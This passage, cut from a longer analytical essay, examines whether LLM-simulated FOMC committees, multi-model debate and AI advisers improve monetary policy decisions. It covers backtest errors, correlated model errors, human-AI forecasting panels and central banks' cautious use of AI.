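6. **Proposal and vote.** The chair proposes a rate. Members signal support, discomfort or dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal before the vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred rates.

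The simulation treats each member's view as a bell curve centred on the rate μ that the member recommends. Its standard deviation depends on the stated confidence *c*:

σ = 25 × (1 − c)/c basis points.

A member who is 50% confident has a σ of 25 basis points, and one who is 85% confident has a σ of 4.4. An argument counts as a noisy estimate *s* of the right rate, with standard deviation τ. After hearing it, the member's view moves to

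(μ/σ² + s/τ²)/(1/σ² + 1/τ²).

Suppose a member favours 3.5% and hears an argument for 4% with a τ of 10 basis points. If the member's own σ is 5 basis points, the member's new view is 3.6%. If σ is 10 basis points, the new view is 3.75%.

This rule could pool information well if the confidence levels reflected how much each member knew. But in the runs for April 2026, all twelve members were between 80% and 85% confident on average, which implies a σ of about 4 to 6 basis points, even though their recommendations ranged from about 3.4% to 3.9%. Because the members were all highly and about equally confident, they could learn little from one another's confidence levels about whom to believe.

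### What the discussion changed

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026 and compared its decisions with the Fed's. Before each meeting they reset the interest rate, the statement and the membership to the real ones, so errors could not build up.

They also put the same private views through a mechanical vote based on Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's work. The chair proposes the median view, and members accept it if it is close enough to their own. Two simple rules provide a further comparison.

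| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings (basis points) | Average error, the 74 meetings with a rate change (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee with discussion | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Mechanical vote on the same private views | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Always predicting no change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 |

The discussion did not make the simulation more accurate. In a separate test, Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the meeting and combined the private views, and the average error fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points. Almost all of the accuracy came from the data and the personas.

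Whether discussion helps or hurts in this simulation depends on how the researchers build it. The version they presented at the European Central Bank (ECB) in March 2026 had an average error of 9.1 basis points, 29% less than the mechanical vote, so discussion seemed to help at that point (Holm-Hadulla, 2026, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*). According to slides by Kazinnik and Sinclair, the final rate in that version was a weighted average of the chair's proposal and the committee's median. By July, the simulation adopted the chair's proposal outright if it survived the vote. Discussion changed the average error by no more than 4 basis points in either version.

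The discussion had a clearer effect on dissent than on error. In a sample of 60 meetings, Kazinnik and Sinclair removed one stage of the discussion at a time. The average error did not change detectably, but dissent rose by about 40% when they removed either the first round or the chair's opening. They conclude that deliberation is "consensus technology rather than information technology".

The threshold for dissent had been tuned so that 4% to 8% of votes would be dissents, as in the Fed's history. Only the change in the dissent rate is therefore a finding. From a starting rate of 6%, a 40% increase would raise the number of dissents per meeting from about 0.7 to 1.0.

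This is a drawback for a central bank that wants to notice errors in time. If discussion removes some of the dissents without changing the recommended rate, the governor gets the same advice with fewer warnings.

### Why the members had little to tell one another

Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, an economist at the ECB, objected that the simulated members differ only in their personas, because they all receive the same information. He asked what would happen if members got their news from different sources, since even professionals' beliefs depend on what they read. The July version still gives every member the same economic data.

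This is a good explanation for why the discussion added so little, though Laarits and colleagues found that members of the real FOMC also argue mostly from public data. A real colleague can mostly offer another way of reading the same figures. A simulated colleague's reading comes from the same model that produced the listener's view, so it is less likely to contain anything the listener missed.

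Holm-Hadulla's other objection concerns what the committee decides. If it only chooses a rate, the median member's preferred rate beats any other in a head-to-head vote. Real committees also choose the wording of their statement and what to signal about future moves, and then there may be no such winner. Suppose three members rank three packages:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
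|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hold, hint at cuts | Hold, no hint | Raise |
| B | Hold, no hint | Raise | Hold, hint at cuts |
| C | Raise | Hold, hint at cuts | Hold, no hint |

Holding without a hint beats a rise by two votes to one, a rise beats holding with a hint, and holding with a hint beats holding without one, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Discussion could be more useful here, because members can negotiate a package or agree on what to vote on first. The real FOMC had a similar dispute in April 2026, when three members accepted the rate but objected to the hint. The simulation cannot show whether discussion helps in such cases, because its members vote only on a rate.

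### Changing four of the twelve members

Membership had a much larger effect than discussion. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran three versions of the committee through four meetings in a hypothetical second half of 2026, in which unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.4% while inflation stays well above target. The committee with its actual members cut its rate by 66 basis points. Replacing four sitting members with historical hawks led to a rise of 43 basis points, and replacing four with historical doves led to a cut of 124. Changing who held a third of the seats could therefore move the rate by about 168 basis points.

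Most of this gap built up over time. At the first meeting, on average, the four hawks wanted a rate only 37 basis points higher than the four doves did. Each decision then became the starting point for the next. Replacing Jerome Powell with Kevin Warsh as chair, by contrast, changed the rate at a typical meeting by about 2 basis points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result shows that personas on a single model can disagree strongly, but the researchers wrote that disagreement into the prompts, so it isn't evidence that the personas would make independent errors. The result also shows how much power an official would have in choosing the personas for a central bank's AI panel.

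### Pressure on the chair and on everyone

The simulation can also test resistance to outside pressure, which the student experiments left out. Kazinnik and Sinclair reran the July 2026 meeting with a President who demanded a rate of 2.625%, one percentage point below the actual rate. In one version, the President influences only the chair, and the program moves the chair's proposal partly or fully to the demanded rate. In the other, the whole committee also knows about the demand.

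Pressure on the chair alone had almost no effect. Even when the chair proposed exactly what the President wanted, at least ten of the other eleven members voted against it. The committee then fell back on its median and set 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without any pressure.

The public demand lowered the rate by about 10 basis points, although it contained no new information about the economy. A public demand for a rise of one percentage point raised the rate by about 11.5 basis points. In both cases the members' own preferred rates moved, and so the median did too. Ten basis points is a small change, but a President can repeat the demand before every meeting.

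Kazinnik and Sinclair attribute the committee's resistance to a captured chair to deliberation, which they say builds the consensus that outvotes him. But every run of this test included discussion, so they cannot tell whether it was necessary. The resistance probably came mostly from the fallback to the median. In the April runs, even the members who favoured the lowest rates wanted about 3.4% before anyone had spoken, so they would have been unlikely to accept 2.625% even without discussion.

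For an AI ensemble, the public demand is the greater danger because no voting rule can remove a shift that every member makes. Models from different developers might shift less uniformly than twelve copies of GPT-4o, but news of the same demand would reach them all.

### An error that twelve personas shared

The simulation did worst between January 2022 and July 2023, when the Fed raised its rate quickly to bring down inflation. Over those 13 meetings, the average absolute error was 22.6 basis points, and the simulated rate was 15.8 basis points too low on average. These figures imply that about 85% of the total error was on the low side.

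The Fed raised its rate by 75 basis points at each of four consecutive meetings from June to November 2022. The rates that Kazinnik and Sinclair list for their simulation imply rises of only 23 to 38 basis points (their text describes the steps as 50). The whole simulated committee stayed too low, and two rounds of discussion did not correct it. If the errors of its hawks and doves had been independent, some members would have overshot and the median would have been close to the Fed's decision.

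A plausible cause is that GPT-4o has learned from decades of central banking that rates usually move in small steps, and applies this pattern whichever persona it plays. A persona can change a member's goals without changing the size of rate change the model treats as normal. Ignorance of these rises is a less likely cause, because the model's training data runs to October 2023 and includes many reports of them.

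These errors are departures from what the Fed did, and the Fed can be wrong too. In January 2022 it left its rate near zero, although inflation had reached about 7%. The simulated committee chose 0.42%, in effect a first rise, and this is one of the twelve largest errors in the backtest. The Fed made that rise seven weeks later, and Lacker is among those who think it acted too slowly.

The backtest therefore shows that discussion did not make the simulation imitate the FOMC better. It cannot show whether discussion improved policy, because better decisions might well have differed more from the FOMC's and lowered the score. Blinder and Morgan's game does not have this problem, since it scores players on inflation and unemployment.

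### Whether the model remembered the answers

GPT-4o's training data covered most of the 218 decisions it was used to reproduce. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it for the rate change at each meeting, without giving it any economic data, it answered correctly for 97% of the meetings.

Backtests can be misleading under these conditions. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite *ChatMacro* (2026), a San Francisco Fed working paper by Alam, Boyle, Li and Sekhposyan. The paper found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked competitive in backtests but became inaccurate when it had to forecast the future.

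Kazinnik and Sinclair give two reasons to think that memory does not explain their results. The average error was 8.2 basis points at the 196 meetings before the end of GPT-4o's training data and 9.1 at the 22 meetings after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, which would be strange if the model were copying them from memory.

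The first argument is weaker than it looks because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed changed rates only six times in that period, all cuts, totaling 175 basis points. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have missed by an average of 8.0 basis points at the later meetings and about 13.1 at the earlier ones. The simulation beat this forecaster by about 5 basis points at the earlier meetings, the only ones whose outcomes it could have memorized, and did worse by 1 at the later meetings.

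That comparison is a little harsh because the simulation gives exact rates such as 3.58%, so it has a small error even when it correctly predicts a hold. If we count only whether it predicted a rise, a cut or a hold, it was right at 18 of the 23 meetings since September 2023, while the no-change rule was right at 17. This is too few meetings to prove that memory helped, but they provide no good evidence of forecasting skill either.

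The second argument shows that the model was not simply looking up the rate. It could still have benefited from a vaguer memory, for example that the Fed cut rates sharply in 2008.

### Forecasts made before the meeting

George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes how the researchers ran the simulation in July 2025, hours before the real meeting, so its forecast could not have come from memory. The simulation produced a rate of 4.42%, within the existing range of 4.25–4.5%, and the Fed held its rate. The simulated members were unanimous, while two real governors dissented.

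The next forecasts were less successful. On 10 April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of 3.5% for the April meeting and 3.75% for June. The Fed held rates at both meetings, with the midpoint of its target range at 3.625%. By their own scoring, they had wrongly predicted a cut and then a rise. They have since corrected the program, which now gets both meetings right, but only in hindsight.

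From July 2026 they planned to freeze a forecast five to seven days before each meeting and publish it alongside prediction-market odds. The paper is dated 12 July, more than seven days before that month's meeting. Its forecast for July, 3.583%, was close to the actual 3.625%, but a hold was easy to predict, and all 29 analysts in Cooper (2026), *Fed Preview*, expected one.

The paper's forecasts for September and October, also made in April, were both 3.75%. The Fed raised its range to 3.75–4% in September and kept it there in October, so both forecasts were 12.5 basis points below the midpoint. These errors shouldn't count for much, because the forecasts were five and six months old. By September, investors considered a rise very likely, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

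The members' individual votes are more revealing. In the simulations of 2026 that began from March data, Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, and Christopher Waller, a governor, dissented most often, in favour of cuts. The real Kashkari dissented in July in favour of a rise. Waller had also spoken in favour of tighter policy if inflation persisted, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady for 5th time in a row* (2026).

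The simulated Waller favored a rate cut in September even in a scenario where oil prices jump again in August, and cited his earlier vote for a cut. The real committee voted unanimously to raise the rate that month. Real inflation was higher than in the scenario, which explains part of the difference. But a persona built from old speeches can also argue in every discussion for a position that the real person has abandoned.

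### Debate among copies of one model

Questions with known answers give a cleaner test of whether discussion helps. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small language model answer questions from seven sets, including arithmetic, medicine and logic. Each copy then received the others' answers and could revise its own. The copies voted after two, three or five rounds, and the researchers compared the result with a vote counted before any debate.

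| Model | One copy alone | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate was best for both models, and longer debates were worse than short ones. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, where the Qwen copies' vote was right 99% of the time before the debate and 67% after five rounds. In another arrangement, one copy read all the answers and wrote a new one for the group. With Qwen, this averaged 66% to 67% accuracy, worse than a single copy working alone.

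Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of how beliefs change, in which each copy holds ten tokens, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a token at random, so it is right 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds a token for each. On average three of the five are right, so the copy ends up with nine right tokens out of 15, which is still 60%.

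In general, a copy that starts with *A* tokens and is right with probability *p* has pA right tokens. After it sees *n* answers from copies as good as itself, it expects to have pA + pn right tokens out of A + n. The share is

(pA + pn)/(A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may lead the copies to the right answer or away from it, but on average their accuracy stays the same.

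Debate can still make the majority vote less accurate. Five independent copies that are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority in 68.3% of cases. After one round of the exchange above, each copy is still right 60% of the time, but all five have added the same tokens, so their errors are now correlated and the majority is right in only 67.5% of cases.

### When an exchange of arguments helps

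The token model leaves out the quality of the arguments. A copy adds one token for its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong and however good the reasons are. Debate improves accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

How much more persuasive they must be depends on how good the panel already is. Let *p* be the share of right answers before the debate, *a* the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises if

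a(1 − p) > bp.

A panel that is right 80% of the time gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong. If debate corrects half of those, the panel gains 10 right answers, but it loses as many if debate also changes one in eight of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. A more accurate panel has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that debate could spoil.

Choi and colleagues tested an ideal case in which a copy that had found the right answer never gave it up. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83%. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Instead, they had copies keep an answer if the majority shared it, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Accuracy was 74% to 76%, better than in an ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% for a plain vote.

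Debate beat voting on some sets of questions. When copies of Qwen played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, they answered 84.2% of the medical questions correctly after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting, a difference of about five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, with similar roles, voting beat debate by a wide margin.

Each of these panels consisted of copies of one small model. Models from different developers should gain more from discussion. Choi and colleagues cite *ReConcile* (2024), in which a round table of different models reasoned better after discussion. They also cite research in which debates often converged on the majority's opinion, even when it was a common misconception.

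The token model suggests that deliberation does not raise average accuracy when weaker models do not recognise a stronger model's skill. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, and each starts with ten tokens. After they see one another's answers, the best model falls to 77% and the other two rise to 62%, so the average is still 67%. To benefit from the best model's skill, the others have to recognise when its argument is better.

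Models debating a problem in mathematics or programming can often establish which answer is right, because a proof or a piece of code can be checked. An argument that 4% is the right interest rate is much harder to check. Platformonomics' *Federal Reserve Issues Federal Agentic Market Committee Statement (October 2026)* (2026), an informal blog exercise, asked three models what the FOMC should do that month. ChatGPT and Claude voted to hold, and Gemini dissented in favour of a rise. The real committee split the same way, with ten votes to hold and two for a rise. If the three models had gone on to debate, Gemini might have changed its vote to match the other two, but nothing in the discussion could have proved which side was right.

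A central bank can check parts of a model's argument for an interest rate. The model may have misread a table, used a figure that statisticians have since revised, or overlooked a report that another model has read. The bank could record each model's rate, let the models correct one another's facts and calculations without mentioning rates, and then ask each model again in private. If a model changes its rate, the bank can see which correction changed it. If the models had also seen one another's rates, the bank could not tell whether a model changed its rate because of a correction or merely to match the others.

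## Panels that combine people and AI advisers

A central bank is more likely to give its committee an AI adviser than to replace the committee with models. It could use the adviser as an extra voice. On a committee of nine, the members would write down the rates they want, the model would recommend one without seeing theirs, and staff would combine the ten numbers. This can help because the model may make different errors from the members. The bank could instead use the model as a common adviser, which every member consults before settling on a view, but this can lead all nine to make the same error.

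### One adviser consulted by everyone

Suppose that nine committee members and an AI adviser each typically miss the right interest rate by 30 basis points. Each error averages zero and is independent of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the variance of each error be 1.

A member who averages their own estimate with the AI's has an error of (own error + AI error)/2. Its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the member's typical miss falls from 30 to 21 basis points, which gives every member a good reason to consult the model.

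The committee's average nevertheless gets worse. The members' own errors still mostly cancel, but each member has also taken on half of the same AI error, which averaging cannot remove. The variance of the average is

(1/4)(1/9) + 1/4 = 0.28.

Without the AI, the variance would be 1/9, or 0.11. With the AI, the committee's typical miss rises from 10 to 16 basis points. If the members had kept their own estimates and staff had given all ten numbers equal weight in the average, the variance would have been 0.10.

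More generally, let *v* be the variance of the AI's error and *w* the weight that each member gives it. The variance of a member's error is then (1 − w)² + w²v, and that of the committee's is (1 − w)²/9 + w²v. A member is most accurate when w = 1/(1 + v), and the committee when w = 1/(1 + 9v). For an AI as accurate as a member (v = 1), these weights are one half and one tenth.

| AI's typical miss (basis points) | Weight each member gives the AI | Member's typical miss | Committee's typical miss |
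|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 10% (best for the committee) | 27 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 50% (best for the member) | 21 | 16 |
| 15 | 31% (best for the committee) | 21 | 8 |
| 15 | 80% (best for the member) | 13 | 12 |

Even an AI that is twice as accurate as a member harms the committee if members give it the weight that is best for them individually. With these weights, the committee gains only if *v* is below 1/7, meaning the AI typically misses by less than about 11 basis points. That is almost as accurate as the committee's average without AI.

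A common adviser also makes errors harder to notice. When each member moves halfway to the AI's estimate, the differences between members shrink by half, so the committee looks more united even when the AI's error has made it less accurate. An AI error of 100 basis points would then pull the committee's average off by 50. If the AI were instead one of ten equally weighted members, the same error would shift the average by 10 and the median by even less.

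These results depend on the members' errors being independent, which they are not. If the members' errors are correlated with one another at more than 0.25, but not with the AI's, even giving half the weight to an equally accurate AI improves the committee's average. At a correlation of 0.6, roughly what the economists' forecasts in Mannes and colleagues' data imply, the committee's typical miss falls from 24 to 19 basis points. But if the AI's errors are as correlated with each member's as the members' are with one another, the typical miss rises from 24 to 25 basis points. The case for a common adviser therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes from people, as well as on how accurate it is.

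### The common adviser that the FOMC already has

For decades, FOMC members have shared a source of advice, the staff forecast, which they receive in a document called the Tealbook. They are free to use other forecasts, including those of economists at the regional Reserve Banks. In practice they stay close to the staff's numbers, according to *The Fed Has a Groupthink Problem. Warsh Can Fix It*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy by an economist who studied members' growth projections from 1992 to 2016. The economist also found that the projections were more accurate when members' views were more diverse.

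The piece calls the staff's forecasts "not good at all" and blames deference to them for the Federal Reserve's slow responses in 2008 and 2021. Two bad episodes are weak evidence about a forecast's average quality, and the Romers found that members' departures from the staff forecast made it less accurate, which suggests the opposite. The two findings are compatible, because the staff can forecast better than a typical member, which makes it sensible for each member to defer to them, while the committee still suffers when the staff are wrong. Jerome Powell, then the chair, partly blamed groupthink for the mistakes of 2021 and said that "everyone had the same model."

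An AI adviser that every member consulted would have much the same effect, but would be harder to correct for. Members know that their colleagues have read the Tealbook, but if they each ask the same model in private, they may mistake nine similar answers for nine separate judgments. The Federal Reserve can compare decades of staff forecasts with what happened, whereas developers replace their models every few months, too often for any one model to build up a comparable record. The regional Reserve Banks' economists now offer some alternative to the staff's view, but they would offer less of one if they all relied on the same model as the Board.

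### Whether AI errors pass into people's forecasts

So far, the harm from a common adviser has only been calculated. Spiro, whose study of correlated errors among three models was discussed earlier, also looked for signs that models' errors were already affecting people.

One test used 179 questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd did tend to move towards what the models would have predicted (the correlation was 0.20). But news may have moved the crowd towards the truth, which is also where the models' forecasts tended to lie. Spiro therefore estimated both influences together:

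change in crowd's forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast).

Suppose the crowd earlier forecast 40%, the models forecast 60%, and the event eventually happens. By this equation, the pull of the truth raises the crowd's forecast by 3.7 percentage points. The pull of the models raises it by 0.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

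Spiro warns that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.073, so it excludes anything close to the half weight in the calculation above. But the crowd moved only about 6% of the way to the truth in those three months, and forecasters had had little time to adopt the new tool.

A bigger problem is that none of the three models Spiro used was available yet in February 2023, so the test could detect an influence only if the early ChatGPT shared their biases.

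Spiro's other test compared people's biases with the models' by topic. If people were copying models, their biases should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT's launch. They became less alike, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). On technology questions, people overestimated the chance of events by 25 percentage points before the launch, the same as the models, and underestimated it by 8 afterwards. On health questions, people's bias moved towards the models'. Neither change means much, because the later period had only eight technology questions and six health questions.

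Spiro warns that models seem to have picked up their biases from people, so a forecaster who consults one may have their own mistake confirmed, where a colleague might have challenged it. The AI's errors would then be correlated with the members', which is the case in the calculation where a common adviser does harm.

Spiro calls for a randomised experiment, and an earlier one comes close. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. They also checked whether the assistants made the crowd less accurate by making its forecasts more alike, and found no consistent sign of it. They had 991 participants but only six questions, which is very few for detecting an error that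 a whole crowd takes from its adviser, because such an error provides only one observation per question, however many people share it.

### Doctors and models make different mistakes

The best evidence for adding AI to a human panel comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) gave five language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 2,133 written cases that doctors had diagnosed on the training platform Human Dx. Doctors and models each listed up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and a program combined the lists by a weighted vote.

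Adding a model's list to those of one or more doctors nearly always improved accuracy. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped slightly. Replacing one doctor in a group with one of the two best models also improved accuracy. Adding a single doctor's list improved every model's accuracy, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor.

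This worked because doctors and models failed on different cases. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, most often in first place. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models were also more likely to name the same wrong diagnosis than a doctor and a model were.

A committee deciding whether to hold or raise its interest rate cannot expect as large a gain. The medical vocabulary that the program used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses are spread over many disorders while correct ones match. When there are only two options, all the wrong votes go to the same one.

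The models could also add less to a good group of people. Five doctors together missed the right diagnosis in 22% of cases, and a model got it right in 17% to 32% of those. A nine-member committee with a large staff is more like the five doctors than a single doctor.

To use fewer doctors, Zöller and colleagues suggest adding a second only if the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. A central bank could similarly use disagreement between its committee and an AI panel to decide which questions to review again, but this would miss errors that people and models share.

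### When people decide how much to trust the model

In that study a program combined the answers, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. People often gain less from a model when they have to make that decision. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases each. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult a language model and 74% for those with only the usual reference works, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access to the model evidently did not ask it the right questions or did not accept many of its good answers.

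In the 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, all from before the current generation of models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A plausible reason is that people who know more than the AI can also tell when it is wrong.

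As AI improves, adding a person's judgment will lower accuracy on more tasks. But experiments like the doctors' trial measure each person's accuracy separately, so they can't show how a group would perform. A committee member who ignores good advice makes more errors, but those errors remain independent of the other members' errors. Some of the stubbornness that looks like a failure in the doctors' trial would therefore be useful on a committee.

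Forecasting experiments point to the same distinction between averaging separate judgments and letting one side adjust to the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they were given the median forecast of a human crowd. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups of 2 to 16 members. Mixed groups did better than all-human and all-AI groups because the people were more varied and the models were individually more accurate.

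The most discouraging recent test is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which people and models predicted how well new business ventures would do. Combining the best person's forecast with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model's alone. Groups of models, groups of people and a group of everyone also did worse than that one model. The people were much less accurate than the best model, and an equally weighted average is less accurate when one side is much weaker. The result is therefore evidence against equal weights, not against mixed panels. The comparison also depends on knowing which model was best, which became clear only after the outcomes were known.

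### Ten professional forecasters and ten bots

Equal weights make more sense when people and models are about equally accurate, and in general forecasting they now seem to be. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the summer season by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

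Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the AI team made it worse, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

Metaculus does not seem to have scored a mixed team of professionals and bots, although it could easily do so because it already has both groups' forecasts for the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots cannot copy them. If two teams are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation *r*, the squared error of their averaged forecasts is (1 + *r*)/2 times that of either team alone. Averaging would lower the squared error by 10% if *r* is 0.8 and by 25% if it is 0.5.

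Metaculus's analysis of the spring season gives some hope that the professional and bot teams make different errors. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the overall scores were close because the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. That difference may not last, since there were only 21 numerical questions. It would matter to a central bank, though, because its forecasts of inflation and growth are numerical.

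The tie also weakens the case against a common adviser, because a team of bots that matches a team of professionals is as accurate as a whole panel. In the nine-member example, the bots would typically miss by 10 basis points instead of 30. The committee would then miss by 9 if its members gave the bots 90% of the weight, which would minimize each member's own error, and by 7 if they gave the bots half. On ordinary questions, AI forecasters may now be good enough for a common adviser to improve a committee's average accuracy, although any large mistake by the AI would still mislead the whole committee.

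A rate-setting committee needs conditional forecasts of inflation, one if it raises its rate and one if it does not. Only one of these things happens, so nobody can score the other forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still an open question how well this carries over to conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

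### What central banks use AI for

Central banks now use AI mostly to prepare information, not as a member of the policy committee. In late 2024, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, surveyed its members' use of AI. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* reports that about a third were discussing AI for internal use extensively and nearly all the others moderately. Many were trying out generative AI to find information, write code and analyse data, but were still at an early stage, according to BIS's *Governance and implementation of AI in central banks*.

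By March 2026, central banks were also exploring uses in economic and monetary analysis, according to the BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026). Mustacchi notes that the European Central Bank uses machine learning to assess the risks around its inflation forecast as new data arrive. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. Interest remains strong, according to Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (BIS, October 2026).

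Central bankers are cautious about going further. According to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar*, more than 60% of respondents to a survey by OMFIF, a forum for central banks and public investors, said that AI did not yet support their core operations. One participant said that AI helps central banks see more, "but decisions must remain with people." OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) also finds no interest among central bankers in handing judgment to machines.

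The common-adviser problem can arise even when people make every decision, as they did in the calculation. It can also arise without anyone choosing a common adviser. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed financial firms and authorities between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Global News reported that 69% of respondents relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models and a little over a third used Anthropic's.

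The survey presents this as a risk of outages and price rises, but it also affects judgment. A rate-setting committee compares its forecast with those of private economists and with financial market expectations. If the committee's staff, the economists and the traders all consult the same two or three models, their agreement is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Who answers for bad advice

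The people who vote are formally accountable for the decision, whatever advice they took. If a member of the Bank of England's MPC votes for the wrong rate because a model's inflation estimate was wrong, the member is still accountable for that vote. Mustacchi points out that the model cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error.

In practice, responsibility may be hard to trace. An economist may have built a forecast on a model's selection of risks, and a committee member may have relied on that forecast without knowing where it came from. Mustacchi argues that human oversight means little unless the people involved can understand, question and reject what the system produces. When AI plays a material part in an analysis, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it and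 who took responsibility for using it.

Such a record would help to explain a single forecast, but it would not show that nine members had relied on the same one. Individual accountability may even encourage that shared reliance, since nobody on the committee answers for how closely the members' errors are related. A member who answers only for their own vote wants to be right as often as possible. In the calculation, that means giving an equally accurate AI half the weight, five times what is best for the committee. Being wrong along with eight colleagues is also safer for a member's reputation than being wrong alone.

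The bank could give someone that job. Each member would record a preferred rate before consulting any model and again afterwards, and someone on the staff would compare the two sets. If the later rates were much closer together, the chair could ask whether the members had learned a new fact or had moved towards the same recommendation. The bank could also average the earlier rates with the AI's, counting the AI as a tenth member.

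## Building AI advisers that fail differently

Ready-made AI models make many of the same mistakes, but a central bank does not have to use them. A developer can vary everything that might cause shared errors, from the training text to the information in the prompt, and nobody can do this with people. For example, fewer potential committee members remember the inflation of the 1970s every year, but a developer can train a forecasting model on data from that decade at any time. So premise 3, that AI advisers' errors are about as independent as committee members', might hold for purpose-built advisers even if it fails for ready-made models.

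### Models from other developers

Buying from several companies is the easiest way to get different advisers. Doing so hardly reduced false agreement in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, but *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports better results on problems with many possible wrong answers. Four models from different developers each attempted 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and their most common answer was right 70% of the time. The most common of 32 answers from one of them, Qwen3-235B, was right 43% of the time. Errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and at 0.47 between models from different developers.

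Part of that gain could come from the other three models being better at mathematics than Qwen. But when Liu compared panels whose members were equally accurate, different models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five of the 30 problems.

The models shared more of their errors in science. When all four agreed on a graduate-level science question, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 99.5% on an easier set of mathematics problems. Some unanimous errors occurred because every model followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's default unit.

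Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, held panels to a harder standard, beating their own best member. Kim formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the best member in 10% of trios on general knowledge, 5% on popular misconceptions and 0.6% on questions that required combining several documents. In every trio, another member answered at least one question correctly that the best member had missed, but voting rarely turned this into a gain.

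### When mixing lowers quality

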